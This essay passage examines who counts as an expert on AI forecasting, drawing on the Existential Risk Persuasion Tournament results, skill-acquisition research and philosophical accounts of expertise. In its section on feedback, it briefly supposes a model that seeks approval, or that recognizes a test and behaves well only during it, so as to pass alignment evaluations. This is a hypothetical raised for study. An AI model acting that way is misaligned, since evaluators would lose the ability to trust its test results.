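Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort makes extinction forecasts more accurate when there is so little evidence to find. They also expect that once a tournament publishes its medians, later participants will just start from those.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this idea in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Over about four months, the participants answered questions with deadlines from 2024 to 2100, discussed their answers in teams, and wrote up their reasons. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what the others would say, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

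The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. These figures cover only part of question 4, since they leave out permanent loss of control. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters.

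The discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if everyone had been examining the evidence methodically, but less so if people were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of an embarrassing result to restrain them. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

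Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is some evidence for the lower estimates, by the logic of reciprocal scoring. But about half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates of AI risk, so someone who shared their view and assumed that others did too would also have predicted well.

Readers of the announcement raised doubts about who took part. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, as had 9 percent of the superforecasters. So the experts' 3 percent shouldn't be read as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

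One reader also pointed to a survey of the public that the Institute ran alongside the tournament. When the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than percentages, people's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody has shown how much smaller. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

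### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

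| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Level reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Level reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gets a logarithmic score of −2.5, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent gets −3.8. Both scores are bad, but the experts' is clearly better.

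A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who insisted on using extinction forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' numbers, because past research had found domain experts to be less accurate. On these AI questions, the domain experts were more accurate. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

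The typical member of each group did no better than two very simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

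The Institute has surveyed a standing panel about AI since June 2025. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. They attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

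Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three of those five between them. This makes the jump less dramatic, but the experts had still expected it to take about five years.

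They did somewhat better on the METR question from the spring of 2026, about the length of tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters are also no longer more cautious than experts on such questions. They expect a model to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030. A committee that learned in 2022 to correct for the superforecasters' caution might now be correcting in the wrong direction.

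### From benchmarks to jobs and extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted past AI milestones well is likely to predict later ones well. That supports using track records for question 1. It might also support using them for question 2, since the AI experts who took part in 2022 expected faster progress than the superforecasters in the long run too. Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the Institute, reports when each group expected a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old video game quickly. The median date was 2046 among nine AI experts and 2060 among the superforecasters.

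The experts' better record on the four AI outcomes is a weak reason to prefer their date. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI models improved, so anyone generally optimistic about AI would have done well on all of them. Domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and the AI experts did well because AI happened to progress quickly.

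For AI systems, passing tests is also different from doing jobs. In December 2024, a writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores but much too pessimistic about AI revenue. Someone who checked only the benchmark predictions would have had reason to lower the writer's economic predictions too, which would have made them less accurate.

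Forecasts about AI replacing workers vary greatly with the definition used. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 21 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or would change the world as profoundly, which is much closer to question 2. The median superforecaster then gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposite problem on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the crowd gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that number, but thought policymakers could learn very little from the forecast because parity was defined as doing well on graduate exams. Narrowing question 2 can make it easier to score, but forecasters then build a record on a different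 question.

On question 4, the Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found almost no correlation. The most and least accurate quarters of participants gave similar estimates. Short-run skill may still help in judging extinction risk, since accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. But if it helped a lot, the most accurate participants should have given estimates closer to the right answer, whatever it is, and further from everyone else's, and there is no sign that they did.

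The choice of questions may be part of what makes AI forecasters hard to check. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If one alignment researcher puts the risk at 70 percent and a colleague puts it at 1 percent, but both expect the same benchmark scores next year, those scores can't help anyone judge which of them is more reliable. A later project looked for short-run questions that would divide the worried from the skeptical. Karger reports that the best one would be expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap between the two groups.

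More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent, and the five AI experts who answered put it at 9 percent. The result will give the superforecaster some feedback on a question related to question 2, but he will still have had none on question 4.

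## Expertise as skill built by practice and feedback

A committee can use feedback to check a forecaster, but many psychologists and some philosophers think feedback is also how people become skilled. On their accounts, an expert has a competence built by training, and reading about a subject isn't enough. Max, who phones a mathematician for every answer, is clearly not an expert on these accounts, because he has never practiced mathematics.

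### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, divided how adults learn a skill into five stages. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with people learning to drive.

| Stage | What the learner notices | How she acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features anyone could recognize | Follows rules | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
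| Advanced beginner | Also features she has learned from examples | Follows maxims, which take some experience to apply | Shifts up when the engine sounds like it is racing |
| Competent | More than she can attend to | Chooses a plan, then reasons out the steps | Leaving the freeway, attends to speed, ignores the gears and decides whether to brake |
| Proficient | What matters, at once | Still has to decide what to do | Feels that she is taking a wet curve too fast, then decides how hard to brake |
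| Expert | What matters and what to do, at once | Responds without calculating | Her foot moves to the brake and presses the right amount |

The competent driver has to choose a plan without knowing whether it will work, and if it fails she can't blame the rules. Dreyfus thinks this is why learners start to care about their choices at this stage, and that they don't progress further unless they do. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who resisted involvement and risk stagnated. He says learners should replay and absorb their successes and failures. Someone who gives a probability for an event in 2100 can't do this with that forecast, because the outcome isn't known yet.

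To show that experts can do without calculation, Dreyfus describes an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had five seconds per move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, yet he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment tested only one player, and Dreyfus doesn't give the scores. Chess positions also often resemble earlier ones, and by one estimate an expert can tell about 100,000 types apart.

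Dreyfus accepts that an expert in an unfamiliar situation has to work things out from rules and facts, as a beginner does. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) add a sixth stage, mastery, but still say that experts act without problem-solving only when things are going normally. If AI began to automate its own development, conditions would not be normal, and an engineer's feel for training runs might be of little use.

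### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson, with Krampe and Tesch-Römer, argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993) that differences between performers, even at the top, are closely related to how much *deliberate practice* they have done, meaning activities designed to improve their current performance. A violinist does this when, instead of playing her favorite pieces all evening, she takes a passage she keeps fumbling, has her teacher point out what goes wrong, and repeats it until she can play it. The task is well defined, the feedback is immediate, and she can try again.

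Ericsson and colleagues saw no important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports. Other psychologists, including Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald, disagreed. In 2014 these three pooled earlier studies and found that practice explained roughly a fifth to a quarter of the differences in performance in games, music and sports, but only about 1 percent in the professions. Ericsson objected that they had counted activities that didn't meet his definition. The dispute continued in 2020, when the review *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reexamined the evidence, including the original studies of violinists and pianists. Both sides agree that concert violinists need practice, but they disagree about how much other factors matter.

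The low figure for the professions could mean that researchers measure professional performance badly, or that professionals rarely get clear feedback on their work. Ericsson also distinguished practice from mere experience, and proposed that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. This fits Collins's report that years of experience did not predict which of Tetlock's political experts forecast better. So the engineer's ten years of work on language models don't by themselves show that her judgment of them is still improving.

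### Tasks that teach and tasks that don't

People learn little from some tasks, however hard they work. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) wanted to explain why decision researchers kept finding that experts made flawed decisions while cognitive scientists found them far better than novices. He concluded that both were right, because competence depends on the task as well as the person. An expert needs domain knowledge, certain psychological traits, the skills to make tough decisions, suitable strategies for making them, and a task that allows good performance.

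Shanteau's list of experts who perform well includes weather forecasters, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. The list of those who perform badly includes clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they do some parts of their work well and others badly.

The experts who do well mostly judge things rather than human behavior. Their problems are fairly predictable, come up repeatedly and break down into parts, and they get feedback on their judgments. Experts can do well in a field that doesn't meet all these conditions. The weather keeps changing, but a forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained and then makes another forecast. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback has to be accurate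 as well as immediate, and that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Question 1, on next year's benchmark, meets most of these conditions. Question 2 is harder, because the date when AI can do every job more cheaply than people depends partly on what companies and governments choose to invest in. Question 4 depends on how people and very capable machines would behave in a situation that has never come up, and it meets almost none of the conditions.

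### Joining knowledge and performance

Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, doubts that knowledge and performance separate neatly, even in fields such as art history, where an expert might seem to be simply someone who knows a lot. Expert mathematicians and art historians not only recall facts but also see how they connect, use the connections to solve problems, and adapt the solutions to new problems. Watson points to research suggesting that people acquire such abilities through extensive, specialized practice, as drivers and violinists do.

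*Expertise and Society* also notes that novices depend on coaches and other experts to break a task into parts and give them feedback. Watson uses these ideas to work toward a single account of expertise. Its main elements are a competence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and the training in the domain that explains that competence.

Treating expertise as a skill built by practice and feedback helps explain why the two alignment researchers disagreed about the risk after reading the same papers. Neither has practiced using those papers to answer questions and then finding out whether the answers were right.

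### What the five people have practiced

Engineers practice training models. They change the data or a setting, watch the results for hours or days, and try again. With small models this is close to deliberate practice, but the largest training runs cost so much that an engineer may see only a few in a career. Alignment researchers practice testing how existing models behave. Superforecasters practice giving probabilities for events in the next year or so, and they see their scores.

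The growth economist mostly practices explaining past growth. She can test a theory against old data, but she may wait decades to see how a long-range forecast turns out. Until then, she gets feedback from colleagues, who can point out a weak argument but can't tell her that the date she forecast is wrong. The official gets practice at following technical arguments, and laboratory staff correct her when she misunderstands one.

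Neither they nor anyone else has practiced forecasting a transition to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This suggests an argument that nobody is an expert on questions 2 to 4. Expertise is skill, and people get good at judging a kind of question only by answering many questions of that kind and finding out how they did. Nobody has found out how they did on questions 2 to 4.

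The claim that people need feedback on the same kind of question is too strong. A lung specialist who treated one of the first COVID-19 patients had never seen the disease, but she had treated other lung infections and was a much better choice than a dentist. A well-tested theory can also make up for missing practice, as it does for asteroid impacts. A more plausible claim is that people need either feedback on similar cases or a well-tested theory. For question 4, there is no such theory and no agreement on which cases are similar.

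Nobody has had feedback on question 4, or on question 2 as a whole. Researchers can get some feedback on question 3, whether a training method would produce unintended goals, by training a small model and seeing what it does. But that feedback can mislead them. If a model that only seeks approval passes the tests, a researcher who expected it to have the intended goal will think she was right. More practice of this sort would make her more confident but no more accurate.

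Expertise may not have to come from training. If someone with no practice made 300 accurate forecasts at her first attempt, a committee would be foolish to turn her away. Someone might also have a natural gift for answering question 4, but without feedback neither she nor the committee could find out, and the committee would have no reason to assume she had it.

### Forecasting as a general skill

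The superforecaster can reply that forecasting is itself a skill, one he has practiced for years and can apply to new subjects. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Dardaman and Gupta (2023) write in *Asking Better Questions* that it competed against over 25,000 forecasters.

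The project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course on probability and common errors of judgment. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. The gain was small overall but substantial for a course that took less than an hour. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without the course would score about 0.18 or 0.19 with it.

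The project also selected the top 2 percent of its forecasters as superforecasters and put them in teams. They stayed ahead the following year, when they should have fallen back toward the average if they had only been lucky. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the superforecasters' lead may have come from working in good teams.

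The questions covered many subjects, so the results are good evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, but much weaker evidence that skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to forecasting twenty years ahead. Forecasts usually get worse as events get further away, and there may be a limit that no amount of practice can overcome. Weather forecasts, for example, become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 essay, mentions only one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years.

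Superforecasters' habits may also work against them when the subject is AI. Good forecasters usually start from a reference class and then adjust slightly for what is new. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, may have worked better for AI, though it usually works worse elsewhere. The essay also gives some experts' opposing view that the many forecasts that were too low amount to one big mistake, because AI capabilities rise together. If so, forecasters may have been unlucky once, and their usual methods could still be right.

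In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, although *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference that summer between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The win fits the idea that forecasting is a trainable skill, because developers can wipe a system's memory and rerun it on past questions as often as they like. However, the Cup has only a four-month horizon.

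People can also use a forecaster's lack of practice as an excuse to ignore forecasts they dislike. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal of his movement. They gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, but admitted that rejecting them the first time they challenged his views was "a bad look."

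On question 2, the superforecaster's general forecasting skill, such as his habit of spreading probability over many dates, should give him some advantage over an untrained person. On question 3, he would depend heavily on the alignment researcher for technical facts. That question is also conditional, which may require a different skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI forecasters of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. On question 4, he has not practiced on questions close to it in subject, distance or rarity.

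### Feedback from benchmarks

The engineer can reply that she does get feedback. Benchmark results arrive within months, so she can write down a forecast for each one and check it. This defeats the argument for question 1.

Forecasters seem to do better when they predict something definite. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues considered most earlier attempts to forecast AI ineffective, perhaps because they were about machine intelligence in general, which nobody could measure. One exception came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onward in a 1995 textbook, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. One correct forecast doesn't demonstrate a practiced skill, but an engineer could now repeat the exercise on dozens of benchmarks.

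Someone who forecasts 50 benchmark scores in a year would get less practice than she would from 50 unrelated forecasts, because most benchmark scores depend on how fast models improve in general. If all 50 scores came in above her forecasts, she might have learned only that models were improving faster than she expected.

That lesson is relevant to question 2, which also requires machines to become cheaper than people at every job, including physical ones. She would need separate feedback on robots, running costs and how often systems fail during long tasks. On question 3, a benchmark score usually doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing. Benchmarks are even less informative about question 4. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

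### Breaking a long question into short ones

A forecaster could also replace a question about the distant future with a series of short ones. Dardaman and Gupta list this among Tetlock's rules for forecasters and report that his team was mapping uncertainties about AI as trees of conditional questions.

For question 2, each year the growth economist could forecast how much paid translation AI will do, what an hour of its work will cost and how many warehouse jobs robots can handle. After ten years of feedback, she would probably be better at forecasting the next year of automation.

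She would still have to combine the short answers into a long one, and small errors can compound. Suppose that six things must happen before AI can do every job, and that each is 95 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. If she says 90 percent for each, her forecast for the whole sequence will be 53 percent instead of the correct 74 percent. Feedback on the separate steps would reveal her mistake slowly, because she would need nearly 200 cases to tell 90 percent from 95 percent with reasonable confidence. The later years may also be unlike the earlier ones. If automation speeds up greatly once AI does most AI research, her ten years of practice will have covered only the slower period.

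This approach could help most with question 3. Before her laboratory trains each new model, the alignment researcher could write down how she expects it to behave in a test designed to expose unintended goals. She could then run the test and compare the results with her prediction. Over several generations of models, she could become good at answering the question for systems she can examine. But she could not practice on a system capable enough to recognize the test and behave well only during it.

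For question 4, the short questions could be about incidents in which people lose control of an AI system for a few hours or days. Predicting these incidents would help the official prepare for them, and forecasters could improve as more occurred. But the forecasters would practice only on incidents that people recovered from, and question 4 is about one from which they don't recover.

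## Expertise as a service, a research role or a reputation

Some philosophers and many sociologists define experts by what they do for other people, or by how other people treat them, rather than by their true beliefs or practice. If they are right, someone might be an expert on question 4 without any feedback on it, as long as she could help a committee that has to think about it.

### Being regarded as an expert

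Under the simplest social definition, someone is an expert in a domain if and only if enough people regard her as one. *Expertise* (Quast, 2016) quotes a version from Neil Agnew and colleagues that requires only one reasonably large group to consider her an expert. By that test, all five people become experts as soon as a newspaper's readers believe its introduction. Any popular quack also qualifies, while Grundmann's unrecognized genius doesn't until other people recognize her expertise.

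Defenders can reply that "expert" often names a role. Quast says people call equity analysts experts on future stock prices even though their predictions usually fail. He also imagines a host who is left with the last stack of cards in a quiz game and so becomes "our expert for ornithology this evening." Television producers use the word similarly when they need someone to talk about AI. This explains a lot of ordinary speech, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the guest.

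Roles also differ between societies. One country might ask its AI companies about extinction while another asks its academy of sciences. On the reputational view, both countries have found experts, even if the two groups give opposite answers. This view treats "expert" as only a title, like "ambassador," even though whether AI will cause human extinction doesn't depend on which country is asking.

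### Helping people who know less

In 2018 Goldman proposed a definition that keeps the social element without relying on reputation. According to Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, the definition holds that a person is an expert in a domain if and only if she can help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out various tasks in that domain that they couldn't manage on their own. She can do this by passing on her special knowledge or skill. Goldman kept his truth-linked definition to explain what gives her this ability.

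An expert who has just moved to town passes this test before anyone has heard of her, and the quack fails it. The official does well too, since she can tell ministers what a laboratory's results mean. On question 4, she or the alignment researcher could help a committee follow the arguments, but couldn't help it answer the question if nobody can answer it reliably.

Croce thinks Goldman's definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. He imagines a chemist who makes discoveries but has no social skills and can't teach. She can't help laypeople, yet she is clearly an expert on chemistry. Goldman could reply that her discoveries will help laypeople once someone else explains them. Croce answers that if indirect help counts, it is unclear what ability all experts are supposed to share.

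The definition is too loose because a person can help someone just by knowing a little more than they do. Croce's examples are a grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe and a friend who passes on what she has just learned in a beginners' Portuguese course. A defender of the definition could exclude both by requiring experts to know more than most people. But that would distinguish experts from the grandmother mainly by how much they know, not by whether they help others.

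Coady rejects any minimum standard for expertise and compares people only with others in their own community. Croce applies this view to Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She can now correct the healer, so on Coady's view she is the community's expert on medicine. She would presumably stop being one if she moved to a city with a hospital. This makes some sense, because whether someone can help depends on who needs the help. In a parliament where nobody knows how developers train a model, a journalist who had read one good book on AI could be very useful, but the members might not realize how little he knows.

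### Serving a client

Quast starts from the fact that people have limited time and ability. It therefore pays to mark out those who can do difficult things for others with less effort. On his account nobody is an expert in isolation. She is an expert for at least one client and a range of tasks, and she must meet five conditions:

1. **Authority.** She is more competent at the tasks than a relevant comparison group.
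2. **Sufficient competence.** She is good enough to do them reliably for a client's benefit, however bad everyone else is.
3. **Difficulty.** The tasks are hard for a relevant group of people but relatively easy for her.
4. **Credit.** She succeeds because of her competence, which she acquired in a proper way, and not by luck.
5. **Responsibility.** She is particularly responsible for doing the tasks.

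Under the difficulty condition, a man doesn't become an expert by reading a recipe aloud to his wife, even if reading it is his job that evening. Quast thinks pool cleaners and tree trimmers can be experts, but he excludes computer systems because he thinks they deserve no credit for their successes and nobody can properly hold them responsible. So on his account, the AI system that won the Metaculus Cup isn't an expert forecaster, however accurate it becomes.

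Responsibility is a problem for long-range forecasters too. Quast says it includes being able to explain one's work, taking due care and being open to sanctions. An AI company can hold the engineer responsible for a failed training run. The superforecaster can explain how he reached his probability of extinction by 2100, but he is unlikely to be alive to face sanctions if it turns out to be a bad one.

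Quast thinks an expert can serve a client by persuading them to drop a goal they can't reach, such as finding the Holy Grail or making gold by alchemy. An expert might therefore serve a committee that wants the probability of extinction by showing it that no useful number is available. Narayanan and Kapoor offer governments roughly this service. To provide it, they would have to be right about the limits of forecasting, but they wouldn't need to produce a better number.

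Clients also use experts to shift responsibility. A minister who says "she is the expert" moves some of the blame for a decision onto her. Quast treats this as a side effect of experts' help, but it gives politicians a reason to want an expert on question 4 whether or not one exists.

Critics object that Robinson Crusoe would not lose his expertise by being alone on an island. Quast replies that Crusoe keeps his competence but probably isn't an expert, because he has nobody to serve. He says the same of chess grandmasters, unless they teach. He thinks psychologists, who treat grandmasters as standard examples of experts, confuse expertise with competence. These exclusions count heavily against his definition, and a committee doesn't need to accept them, because it wants the engineer's competence, which she had before it called her.

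### Advancing a field

On Croce's research-oriented account, a person is an expert in a domain if and only if she can contribute to its progress, which she can do by giving true answers to its disputed questions. To be able to do this, she must understand the domain better than most people. That means fitting her beliefs about it into a wider picture, grasping many of the connections between them and seeing which of them matter. She also needs traits that make for good research, such as curiosity, creativity and perseverance.

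This account excludes Denny, a ski instructor who memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions to help his brother cheat in an exam. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he couldn't answer a question that wasn't on the list. The account also excludes an outstanding scholar who remembers everything she knew before a car accident but can no longer do research or learn anything new. Her exclusion is harder to accept, because in many subjects she would still be worth consulting for years, though in AI perhaps only for months.

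A family doctor raises the same problem on a larger scale. If she has diagnosed patients accurately for thirty years but does no research and would be no good at it, she isn't an expert on medicine by Croce's definition, though her patients would call her one. Croce would call her an *epistemic authority* for her patients, because she is more reliable on the subject than they are and uses her ability to teach or explain to answer their questions. But the grandmother is also an epistemic authority for her grandson, and people looking for an expert usually want to tell her and the doctor apart. It might be better to say that medicine has experts at treating patients and experts at advancing knowledge, and that some people are both.

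Of the five people, the alignment researcher fits Croce's account best, at least on question 3, because she can design an experiment that settles a disputed point about how models learn. The engineer may qualify on how to train models. The growth economist can advance the study of growth, but she is an expert on question 2 only if her work can also yield true answers about when machines will do every job. The superforecaster gives true answers to disputed questions about the coming year, though Croce would ask whether he understands AI better than most people. The official doesn't qualify, even though the committee may learn the most from her.

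### Whether experts need the public's trust

For Goldman and Croce, an expert needs an ability, whatever the public thinks of her. *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) argues that on matters affecting the public she also needs the public's trust. Its main case is a disagreement from September 2021. The committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it thought the benefit was small and the possible harm uncertain. American health officials recommended them. A few days after the committee's decision, the British government authorized the vaccines anyway, citing wider concerns such as disruption to schooling.

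Giubilini and colleagues consider a parent deciding whom to believe about vaccines. To check whether someone has mostly true beliefs about them, the parent would already have to know the truth, and then she wouldn't need an expert. People therefore have to treat someone as an expert before they find out whether that person is right. They conclude that, at least on public matters, nobody can be an expert unless the relevant public trusts them as one. In their view, experts should earn that trust by admitting uncertainty and disagreement, and by being open about the value judgments behind their advice, such as how much evidence is enough.

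In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, one of several replies published in the journal *Diametros* in 2025, Watson (2025) points out that if experts must have the public's trust, the public can never wrongly distrust an expert. He asks how many people have to trust someone before she counts as an expert, and whether creationists and evolutionary biologists would both have authority if the public trusted them equally. He also rejects a milder reading, on which expertise itself is objective and only an expert's authority depends on how the public sees her. He argues that if one person has a better view of something than another, her report of it deserves more weight even if nobody believes her, as happened to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth who was right but never believed.

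Giubilini and colleagues sometimes make a weaker claim, that expertise consists of whatever features *warrant* trust, which an unpopular expert could have. In *Trusting Experts?*, Di Nucci (2025) finds it obvious that an expert must deserve trust but denies that she must actually have it. One of his examples is a brilliant nerd who communicates badly, much like Croce's chemist.

Watson also argues that public approval adds nothing to the authority experts gain from training, peer review and long testing of each other's work. He takes an example from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1995 Shell wanted to sink a disused oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the sea. Environmental groups objected, and Shell cut it up on land instead. All sides later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment. He also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. When the private emails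 of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for dishonesty.

Watson is more convincing about what makes someone an expert, but his defense works best for a field with established methods, such as virology. When experts within such a field disagree, he says, laypeople should suspend judgment until the field reaches a settled view. A committee that followed this advice on question 4, after hearing the two alignment researchers, might have to suspend judgment until 2100. The researchers' training and publications wouldn't show the committee which of them is right, since both can do good research on today's models.

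### Experts chosen by publication

AI Impacts relies on this kind of peer recognition when it surveys people who have published at leading AI venues, 2,778 of whom answered the latest round. The reviewers who accepted their papers were judging research, so the respondents, like Hinton, are treated as experts on the future of AI because of a reputation they earned for their research.

The AI Impacts surveys are a reason to be careful about treating AI researchers as experts on the future of AI. Asked when machines would be able to do every task, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. Asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Language models improved a great deal in that year, so some change was reasonable, but that improvement doesn't explain the 69-year gap between the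 two wordings.

In its report on the survey, AI Impacts says that the respondents' expertise is in AI and that, as far as it knows, they have no unusual skill at forecasting. On the reputational view, they could still be experts on question 2, because newspapers and governments treat them as such. On Goldman's functional definition, they would have to help someone work out the answer, and so far they have mostly shown how uncertain it is.

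### A subject without a field

Karnofsky drew a more radical conclusion in *AI Timelines* in 2021, when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had produced many of the technical reports he relied on. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future," and put the chance of it arriving at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He said these claims contradicted no expert consensus, because no field of experts was devoted to studying them.

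Karnofsky argued that no job or degree makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive, and that the relevant questions range from neuroscience to economic history. He thought it would be a mistake to rely on AI researchers alone, because they seemed not to have thought very hard about the matter and because building a technology is different from forecasting it. He compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

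Karnofsky also doubted that the subject suited a university department. He thought that forecasting transformative AI was more like modeling who will win an election, or trading on whether a price will rise, than like political scientists' research on how governments and voters interact or economists' research on why recessions happen.

The comparison supports listening to superforecasters as well as people who build AI. But unlike election modelers and traders, people who forecast transformative AI don't regularly find out how accurate they were. Karnofsky himself notes that climate science, an academic field, does a lot of forecasting, so the need to forecast may not be the main obstacle.

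### Acting before a field exists

Karnofsky expected many readers to want a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts before they took his claims seriously. He agreed that the existing discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but gave three reasons not to wait:

1. There may not be time. He compares the situation to a slower version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which every extra year of preparation is valuable.
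2. Taking a claim seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. His colleagues published detailed reports and commissioned outside reviews, and he thought the main argument had survived.
3. Someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a very important problem. He thinks some risk of self-delusion is worth accepting to avoid that.

The argument from urgency is partly circular. Waiting is dangerous if transformative AI is likely to arrive soon, but a field would have to establish how likely that is. The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison, because epidemiology and virology already existed when it began.

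The outside reviews are real evidence, but each covered only part of the argument. For example, machine learning researchers reviewed the report on the cost of training a very capable model, and economists reviewed the one on explosive growth. All of them could have missed a mistake in how the parts fit together. Attention also may not bring the criticism Karnofsky hopes for, because people who find an idea silly may keep ignoring it while those who find it exciting apply for grants to work on it.

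His third reason would also support acting on many other alarming claims that no field has examined, and nobody can act on all of them. Karnofsky limits it by asking people to look hard for flaws first. That helps, but flaws are harder to find when the people around you already believe the argument.

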